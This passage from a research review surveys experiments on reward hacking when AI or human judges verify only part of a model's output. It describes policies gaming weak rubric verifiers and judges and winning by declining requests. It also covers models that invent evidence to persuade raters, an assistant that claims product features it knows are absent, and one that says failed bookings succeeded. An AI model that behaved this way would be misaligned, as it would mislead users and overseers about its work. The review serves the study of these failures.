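How these findings affect training depends on whose judgments a developer uses. Search Arena's voters were ordinary users. Miroyan and colleagues released the dataset and suggest using it to train reward models, possibly combined with objective measures such as whether citations match their claims. Without such a measure, a reward model that learned the pattern in these votes would give an irrelevant citation almost as much credit as a supporting one.

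Occasional clicks would do little to correct this. Suppose voters read a random 1% of citations, which is generous given the browsing data. The hurried report from earlier sections has five unsupported claims, and a voter would miss all five about 95% of the time. Real clicks also aren't random, since people presumably open the pages that interest them.

Developers could also use clicks as a signal of quality, but their meaning is unclear. Li and Aral found that participants who had more trust in an AI answer clicked more and spent less time on it, whereas in Ding's experiment those who checked citations trusted the answers less. A click can therefore come from interest or doubt, and training that rewarded clicks might favour attractive links over accurate ones.

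Paid raters work under different conditions from ordinary readers. They may have explicit instructions to check accuracy, as Google's contractors did, but they may also have a time limit and little reason to care about the answer. None of the studies in this section observed contractors working for an AI company. Participants in the trust experiments weren't working as raters, so their click rates are a poor estimate of what contractors do.

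SciArena's first voters are probably the closest equivalent to well-chosen expert raters, and they did favour supporting citations. But Hou and colleagues warn that experts also take shortcuts when they assess citations, and that instructions for collecting preferences often leave the criteria vague. They recommend giving raters explicit criteria for citations and tools that make the cited content easier to understand.

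## Training experiments with AI judges that miss things

Votes and clicks show what raters overlook, but not what a model learns from being trained on those raters' judgments. To study this, researchers train the same model with judges of different quality and compare the results. They mostly use AI judges, which are easy to swap.

### One policy, two verifiers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical questions and, in separate runs, on science questions. Each question had its own rubric. The two runs in each field differed only in the verifier: one used GPT-4o-mini, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model.

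A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Judged by the panel's majority vote, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed a criterion in 10% of its medical judgments and 20% of its science judgments on answers from the untrained model. GPT-OSS-120B did so in about 5% of its judgments in each field.

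Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier now passed but had failed 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects, weighted by their points in the rubric:

exploitation rate = points newly credited but rejected by all three panel members / all points newly credited

If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 200 points, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 78 of those points, the rate is 39%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

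With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had nearly the same exploitation rates as the small one under GPT-4o-mini in medicine, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points, although the panel gave their answers higher scores overall.

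The rate covers only the newest credits, so 65% doesn't mean that most of the policy's points are undeserved. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out, even if false credit arrives at a steady pace. For example, if each 25-step period brings 20 points of false credit while real credit falls from 30 points per period to 10 over training, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of false credits did grow.

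Training with the weak verifier improved the policy at first. In medicine, the panel's score for its answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and was 0.28 at step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.32 and stayed there. The weak-verifier policy's slight decline is a mild case of over-optimization. The score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to the end, or close to it, so a developer relying on that score would have had no reason to stop training.

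*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026), a later study from Scale AI, found a larger decline with newer policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 20 times the price, graded answers to questions from benchmarks outside the training data. The score Sonnet gave the largest policy on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak. On medical questions, Sonnet's score for that policy peaked around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Randomly leaving some criteria out of each reward reduced the decline but did not stop it.

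The policy in the first study could have written much better answers from the start. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubric in the untrained model's prompt, the panel gave its answers 0.75, about twice the best score that the policy reached under GPT-4o-mini without seeing the rubric. The researchers used the rubric's effect on the policy to build a warning sign that doesn't need the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers became when they removed it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Under GPT-4o-mini, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

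### How the verifiers went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected and had AI models sort them by type of mistake. Three types accounted for nearly equal shares. One criterion from the medical rubrics can illustrate all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

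- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The verifier passes an answer that makes the comparison but never mentions dilution.
- **Implied content treated as stated (35%).** The answer says only that red cells become less concentrated during pregnancy. The verifier infers the rest and gives credit for it.
- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The answer says that blood volume rises in pregnancy, which is on the topic but is a different claim.

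The verifier made these mistakes even though it had the full answer, the full criterion, and an instruction to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. It checked, roughly, whether the answer dealt with the right subject, much like checking that a cited page is on topic without checking that it supports the claim.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. If the policy had found a trick, one kind of mistake should have become more common than the others. It seems more likely that the policy learned to mention more rubric items, often too loosely to deserve the points.

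### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong verifier applied the rubric far better, yet the policy it trained still got worse in ways that the rubric hardly covered. On 500 medical questions, the panel compared that policy's answers with the starting model's. With the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

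| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% rewarded them for being free of errors or for leaving something out. This is probably because an expert can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might say.

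A policy trained on such rubrics scores higher by adding material. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the share of safety-disclaimer criteria they met rose from 26% to 60%. A better verifier can't correct this, because even one that applies the rubric perfectly awards the points for a required fact followed by three false claims.

Training seems to have added errors mostly by adding claims. The rating scale for factual correctness counted errors, so an answer with one or two wrong claims scored 5 and an answer with five or more scored 1. A longer answer would therefore score worse even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong. When answers to a question met more of the criteria that reward added content, they also tended to contain more wrong claims, but the proportion of wrong claims did not change. This fits neglect better than faking, although a patient who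 reads the answer still sees more false statements.

Stronger verification roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four fifths in science. But the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics that put more weight on errors, so the evidence for the explanation is correlational. The HealthBench gains look less impressive because about three quarters of that benchmark's weight also goes to criteria that reward answers for containing something.

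### Whether AI panels can stand in for the truth

The exploitation rate treats the panel's unanimous rejection as correct. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the AI judges' verdicts with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from human experts in each field. Their measure gives passes and failures equal weight, and a perfect score is 100. The panel members scored 79 to 81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

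By this test, the strong verifier is as good as the panel that judges it. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits under GPT-OSS-120B, so some of those rejections may be the panel's mistakes. The difference between the two verifiers is better supported, because it also appeared on HealthBench. But each configuration ran only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the details.

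The expert labels also covered ordinary answers from older GPT-4 models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that training against a judge can produce answers that fool other judges too. They used GPT-OSS-120B, which was also Scale AI's strong verifier, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, used those models as judges to train policies, and then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the policies.

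Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Policies trained against them earned rising scores from their own judge but eventually falling scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Other judges reasoned before scoring, and policies trained against those scored very well with GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these policies had learned to decline the request and argue that declining was right. The answers also fooled GPT-4.1 in a widely used benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing.

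This is a clear case of faking, and the trained policy had never received a reward from either of the large judges it fooled. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar transfer when Gemma-3-12B was both the policy and its judge on maths problems. In three of five runs, the judge's approval rose by 16 to 21 points with no detectable change in the number of correct answers. A judge from a different model family, given the same answers, also passed a larger share of the wrong ones.

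Agreement among three AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially about answers from a policy trained against a fourth. If the panel misses the same errors as the verifier, the measured exploitation rate will be too low.

### Maths problems with known answers

Maths problems avoid this difficulty, because researchers can hide the correct answers from the judge and use them to measure what the policy learned. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school word problems with judges of different sizes. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the results for the smallest policy, which has half a billion parameters, over 150 steps.

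| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The weakest judge eventually accepted every answer from a policy that had almost stopped solving problems. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted more answers than before, though accuracy did not improve. It passed one solution, from a somewhat larger policy, that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The sum takes seconds to check, but the solution reads smoothly up to the last line.

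Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The smaller policy still didn't improve detectably, so its flat accuracy under the best judge may be due more to the policy than to the judge. The policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 5 points with this reward but didn't improve detectably with any of the judges.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained the most capable policy in this group of experiments, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. They used competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, and the policy started slightly below that. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the policy's accuracy to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. After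 the peak, accuracy fell while the scores the judge gave kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge.

A policy can therefore surpass its judge and still learn from it for a while. But without known answers, a developer wouldn't know when training had stopped helping.

### CHERRL and its planted flaws

A real judge has many flaws at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a policy has exploited. CHERRL, which Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plants a single known flaw in a judge that otherwise grades normally:

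training score = clean score + α · b

The clean score is an AI judge's ordinary rubric grade, between 0 and 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so the feature was worth half the rubric. The software records the clean score and the bonus separately, so researchers can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers.

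The four features were certain words or stock phrases, a warm tone with good wishes or polite closings, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one of medical questions and one of instructions with detailed constraints, for eight runs in total. They counted hacking as having started once the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

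| Feature | Task | Onset of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Warm tone | Instructions | none | not reported |
| Three-part format | Medical | none | not reported |

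In the six runs with hacking, the training score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The policies that exploited words and tone scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the starting model, but the self-praising policy dropped to 36.1. On a test of instruction following, all three hacked policies scored below the starting model.

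The AI judge that gives the clean score is also flawed. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by about 0.1 on average.

CHERRL also differs from a skipped check because its judge grades the whole answer and adds a planted bonus for self-praise. Its highest-scoring output is a good answer that also praises itself, whereas a judge that skips part of the work can give a top score to an answer that is wrong in that part. CHERRL is therefore better evidence about when policies find shortcuts than about what happens to work that nobody checks.

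### Which shortcuts a policy finds first

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tends to accompany good work early in training. For example, a feature that appears in half of the successful answers (odds of 1 to 1) and a quarter of the unsuccessful ones (odds of 1 to 3) has an odds ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

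Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset. Self-praise, which mostly accompanied failure, took more than 450 steps to take hold. The earlier covariance formula, applied to the share p of answers with the feature, suggests why. For a small training step of size η,

change in p ≈ η · [Cov(clean score, b) + α · p(1 − p)]

Early on, before the bonus matters much, the first term reinforces features that accompany success. The first term is negative for features that accompany failure, so the bonus has to outweigh it before training reinforces them.

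Rare features are hard to find because they make the second term small. With α = 0.5, the term is about 0.105 if 30% of answers have the feature, but only 0.005 if 1% do. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that rarity explains the two runs without hacking, since models seldom add good wishes to a constrained writing task or force a medical answer into three parts. These shortcuts might still emerge in a longer run. Rarity could also explain part of the odds-ratio pattern, because the experiment did not hold the features' initial frequency constant.

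In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) fine-tuned a policy with 1.5 billion parameters to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer at chosen rates, then trained it on maths problems with real, unmodified judges. Before the training with judges, they multiplied how often the policy produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. For example, with 256 answers per step, a kind that makes up 4% of answers and passes 30% of the time earns about 3 rewards, while one that makes up 0.3% and passes 90% of the time earns about 0.7.

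In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind of shortcut with the highest product. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them, so a list of a judge's weaknesses isn't enough to predict which one a policy will use. The product predicts only the first shortcut, because another kind that the judge accepted more readily sometimes took over later. The policy almost never produced such answers before the fine-tuning, and without the fine-tuning no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

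Exploitation appeared only on hard problems. When most honest attempts at a problem fail, a worthless answer that the judge accepts scores far above the average and gets a large boost. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this boost is about 2.6 times what it would be on easy problems. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which may have contributed to the difference.

It also matters whether a judge makes the same mistake on many tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied programs that check answers and found more hacking when the same error earned a reward across many prompts. Two repairs that removed the same number of a program's errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. Counting a judge's mistakes can therefore be misleading if some form a pattern that a policy can exploit across tasks and others are isolated.

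Once a policy finds a shortcut, it usually starts using it much more often. In most of the CHERRL runs with hacking, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The three-part format was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made almost no difference to that pace. The researchers think the format was hard for the policy to write. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. This explanation rests on one slow run with one small model, and a larger policy that could write the format easily might have adopted it as fast as the other features.

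## Experiments on whether models learn to mislead human raters

The policies in the last section learned to fool AI judges. People might see through the same tricks, so the effect on human raters has to be tested separately. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators to judge outputs from models before and after RLHF. They concluded that RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing to people. Other researchers later re-ran part of the experiment and found that the policy in that part had lacked most of the information it needed.

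### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of long texts with multiple-choice questions. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, picked an option and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs for problems from the benchmark APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

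The researchers trained the reading policy in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated how raters check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and better than correctness did (0.49). Checking only two tests out of 34 is a clear example of partial verification, and apparently a realistic one.

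People took part only after training, when 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. They didn't know which outputs came from the trained models, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

The freelancers had the text on screen but only three minutes to decide. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. They would take about 20 minutes to read at the speed of the raters in the mouse-tracking study. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

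### More approval without more correct answers

Training made evaluators more likely to approve the outputs, while correctness barely changed.

| Measure | Reading, QuALITY reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

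*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, gives the drop in correctness for the Chatbot Arena version as 1.8 points. Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that false positives rose by "24.1%" in reading and "18.3%" in programming, which are percentage-point increases. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong outputs about 60% more often than before in both tasks.

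After the model was trained with the QuALITY reward model, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance, even with the text in front of them. Their approval rate rose by 6 points and their error rate by 15.6 points. If correctness stayed the same, they must also have rejected about 5 more correct answers per 100 outputs. Greater trust alone would not explain those rejections, which suggest that the model's arguments had become a worse guide to which answer was right.

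Wen and colleagues counted only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in the mix of errors would not distort the false-positive rate. This works well for the reading task because each question has only two options. Both versions of the policy must have picked the same wrong answer, so only the argument differed.

It works less well for programs, which can be wrong to different degrees. The paper gives full test results for four pairs of incorrect programs. The trained policy's program passed more tests than the original policy's in two pairs and fewer in the other two.

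Lazy or unusually gullible evaluators don't seem to explain the change. Depending on the experiment, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on both sets of reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

As a control, the researchers also trained the policies on actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less. The results therefore depended on the choice of reward as well as on further training.

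The reading policy made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the false evidence looked more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the trained policy supported its answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

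Before training, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to check by reading.

### Missing stories

Lukas Fluri and Aaryan Chandna, advised by Micah Carroll, originally wanted to build on this work, but they found two problems with the reading task when they examined the code. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in 2026 on the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

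The first problem was that the reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's response, not the text the question was about. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The critics write that the paper never mentions this. An appendix table lists the QuALITY reward model's inputs without the text, but it also omits the text from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

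The second problem was that the policy also saw very little of the text. The code cut it off at 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to determine the answer. GPT-4o answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full texts, so its classifications are probably reasonably reliable.

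The policy had so little information that it mostly guessed. In the critics' re-runs, it learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. The checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already chose option B in 88.5% of cases. The policy could have earned a higher reward by arguing more persuasively for its guess, but hardly by reading more carefully.

The critics then fixed the version with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They gave the full text to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking.

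That improvement may not all come from better reading. A model with the full text should score above 49% on two-option questions, and the critics attribute the low starting score mostly to limited fine-tuning. Their appendix reports a rise from 36% to 70% during training and a temporary increase in unfinished answers near the start, so some of the gain could come from learning to finish an answer in the required format. The new prompts also describe an automatic check that marks whether each quotation matches the text word for word, which makes invented quotations easier to spot.

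To separate the effect of the missing text from the effects of the other changes, the critics ran the new model under the original restrictions, giving the reward model none of the text and the policy only a short piece of it. Accuracy stayed close to chance. The critics still say there was no reward hacking, because they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls.

That definition is narrower than the usual one. The proxy reward rose in this run too, so it may still be reward hacking in the usual sense. Wen and colleagues' finding also didn't depend on a fall in accuracy. Only a new human study could show whether the arguments from the critics' run had become more misleading, and the critics didn't do one. They also didn't repeat the experiment with the QuALITY reward model. Each run took about three days on eight A100 graphics processors, and they had a small academic budget.

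According to the ICLR Blogposts critique, the original authors consider the limited information intrinsic to their design because real evaluation has the same limits. The first author explained that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either. The critics reply that those judges had other aids for judging whether an argument was correct, none of which the reward model had.

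The authors' defence is fairly convincing for the reward model, since someone who has ten minutes to rate a report with forty sources is not much better off than a judge without the sources. The defence is much weaker for the policy, because a developer who trains a model to answer questions about a document will normally give it the document. The paper presented its result as emerging from standard, innocuous practice, and training a policy that has to guess most of its answers doesn't fit that description.

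### What survives in the programming task

The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. Between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that this limit encouraged dense code, which people find harder to follow. They explored this task only briefly and did not retrain the policy.

However, most of the problems reached the policy in full, and the reward came from tests that were actually run, so this part of the study is better evidence about partial verification than the reading task is. Training on two easy tests produced programs that passed easy tests but were no more likely to be correct. The evaluators also wrote mostly easy tests, so they missed the errors that the training tests had not caught.

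This is closer to neglect than to faking. The reward depended only on the two tests, so making a program hard to read didn't increase it. The complexity must have been a side effect, perhaps of the length limit, rather than an attempt to hide errors, but it still made the evaluators' job harder.

The reading task shows faking, because the trained policy argued more convincingly for the same wrong answers. But that policy had little opportunity to improve honestly.

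Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Similar probes had identified bad behaviour almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, but this one did little better than chance on the RLHF model. Wen and colleagues take this as a warning that methods tested on deliberate deception may fail on the unintended kind. The probe may also have failed because the model doesn't represent its own errors as errors, which would leave nothing for the probe to detect.

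### Who had the text

Between them, the two teams tested only two of the four possible combinations of who has the text.

| | Reward model has the text | Reward model lacks the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy has the full text** | Critics' repaired run: accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | Not reported |
| **Policy has a short piece of it** | Not reported | Original run: accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, and human approval rose. Critics' restricted run: accuracy stayed near chance |

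The critics' main comparison changes both conditions at once, so it shows that the missing text made a large difference, but not whether the text mattered more for the policy or the reward model.

The top-right combination matters most for partial verification. It describes a research assistant that has read its sources but is rated by someone who hasn't. The outcome is hard to predict. A policy that has read the text can probably argue better for the right answer, since real quotations will tend to support it. If so, even a judge without the text would favour correct answers to some extent, and training should improve accuracy at first. But if the policy can argue equally well for either option, the judge would no longer favour correct answers, and training would reward only persuasive writing.

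The original experiment was unlikely to show the policy's accuracy either falling or rising. The policy started near 50% on two-option questions, which is the level of guessing, so its accuracy could fall very little, and without the text it had little means of improving.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, came close to the missing combination using QuALITY texts. As a comparison for their main experiment on debate, they trained a "consultant", a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, to argue for one of two answers. The consultant had the whole text, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages that the consultant quoted.

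During training, the judge went from siding with the consultant in 36% of cases to 50%, but its verdicts became no more accurate. Half of the consultant's answers were correct, so the judge must have become about 14 points more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Part of this increase may have corrected the judge's initial distrust. But the consultant also gave the judge less evidence. It quoted about 70% fewer words, although that change was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated the first. A second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, responded much less consistently to the consultant's new style.

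This doesn't show what would happen in the missing combination, because the experiment assigned the consultant an answer to argue for. A consultant with the wrong answer couldn't switch to the right one, however much information it had from the text. The experiment shows that training can make a well-informed model more persuasive without making it more informative, but it didn't test whether a model that chose its own answers would give up correct ones.

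The maths policies in the last section chose their own answers, but their judges lacked skill rather than information. Accuracy improved for a while in Kenton and colleagues' experiment but not detectably in Wang's, and either result might occur when judges lack information instead. These judges were also AI models, so none of this work replaces a study in which human judges rate a policy that has information they lack.

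### Product features that the user can't see

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied another setting where an assistant is better informed than the user. They used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. In their simulated shop, the assistant helps a user choose between three products. The assistant may have a table of each product's features, but the user can see only the prices.

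The researchers picked the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and varied what the assistant knew about the feature the user wanted. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters claimed the product had the feature, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
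|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common in the test. Before RLHF, when the assistant claimed that a product had a feature, its information confirmed the claim about 73% of the time. After RLHF, that fell to about 39%. If a user had ignored the assistant and assumed that every product had the feature, the information would have confirmed the assumption 33% of the time, so a "yes" from the trained assistant gave users very little information.

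The assistant seems to have kept track of the facts even as it stopped reporting them. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs by asking multiple-choice questions and recording the probability p that it gave to a statement being true. They compared this with its explicit claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", to compute a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index of 0 means the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly (or reverse them, as in consistent lying), and an index of 1 means the two are unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it.

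The index is a rough measure of indifference, because an assistant that says "yes" to nearly everything tends to score high whether it is indifferent to the truth or has learned that "yes" pleases people. The claims about missing features are more direct evidence, since the correct information was in the assistant's prompt.

The assistant was faking, since its claims shifted toward the false answer that users would like to hear. When the information was missing, it bluffed, which misleads users in the same way. After training, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating.

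Some of the misleading statements were literally true. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, and give the example of an assistant that mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. Paltering became much more common after RLHF, and its estimated harm to the quality of users' purchases nearly doubled, while the harm from unverified claims hardly changed. Checking each statement against a source would catch an invented feature but not paltering, because the assistant misleads by leaving something out.

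The experiment compares a model before and after RLHF. It doesn't include a version trained on ratings from users who could see the features, so it can't show how much of the change came from the users' lack of information. The trained models came from *RLHS*, which proposes a different remedy in which users give feedback after they know the consequences.

### A booking that failed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one of their four settings, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. This setting closely resembles the hidden error messages in the formal theory.

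Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, often told users the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book, for example by asking for more details. It also tried to talk users out of the trip, in one case by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

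Claiming that a failed booking succeeded is a clear case of faking. The starting model had safety training and, apart from some cases in another setting, almost always behaved well at first. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar problems appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini review the training conversations and remove those it considered harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from learning to lie about success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. GPT-4o-mini was also a partial verifier, because it recognised obvious lies but was worse at recognising when the assistant asked a discouraging question to avoid admitting a failure.

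Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence.

In one setting in this study, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges and rewarded it for encouraging them. This was not a case of partial verification. The users could see the whole response and liked it, so closer checking would not have changed their ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

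The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, mostly by another copy of Llama 3. Williams and colleagues argue that testing real users in these settings would be costly and might be unethical. They cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with people, but the problems with the reading task have since weakened that evidence.

Carroll worked on both the simulated-user study and the critique of Wen and colleagues, and the two are compatible. According to the critique, training on human feedback does create an incentive to mislead, and released systems have already misled people as a result, as in the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, but the feedback came from users, not paid annotators. Williams and colleagues give one reason to expect a difference. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only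 weaknesses that many annotators share. Failing to check what happened out of view could easily be one such weakness.

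## Evidence from real training runs and released systems

Most of the experiments so far used small models in training runs that researchers designed to study the problem. Developers have also described a few failures in their own training runs, where they know what they rewarded. Outside researchers have audited many more models after release, but they can only infer what happened in training from the finished product.

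### The robot hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes early work with DeepMind on training simulated robots from human judgments. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one closer to the goal. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The same work produced the grasping failure mentioned earlier, in which the robot only placed its hand between the camera and the object. The raters had trouble judging depth, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as a cue and reports that this dealt with the problem.

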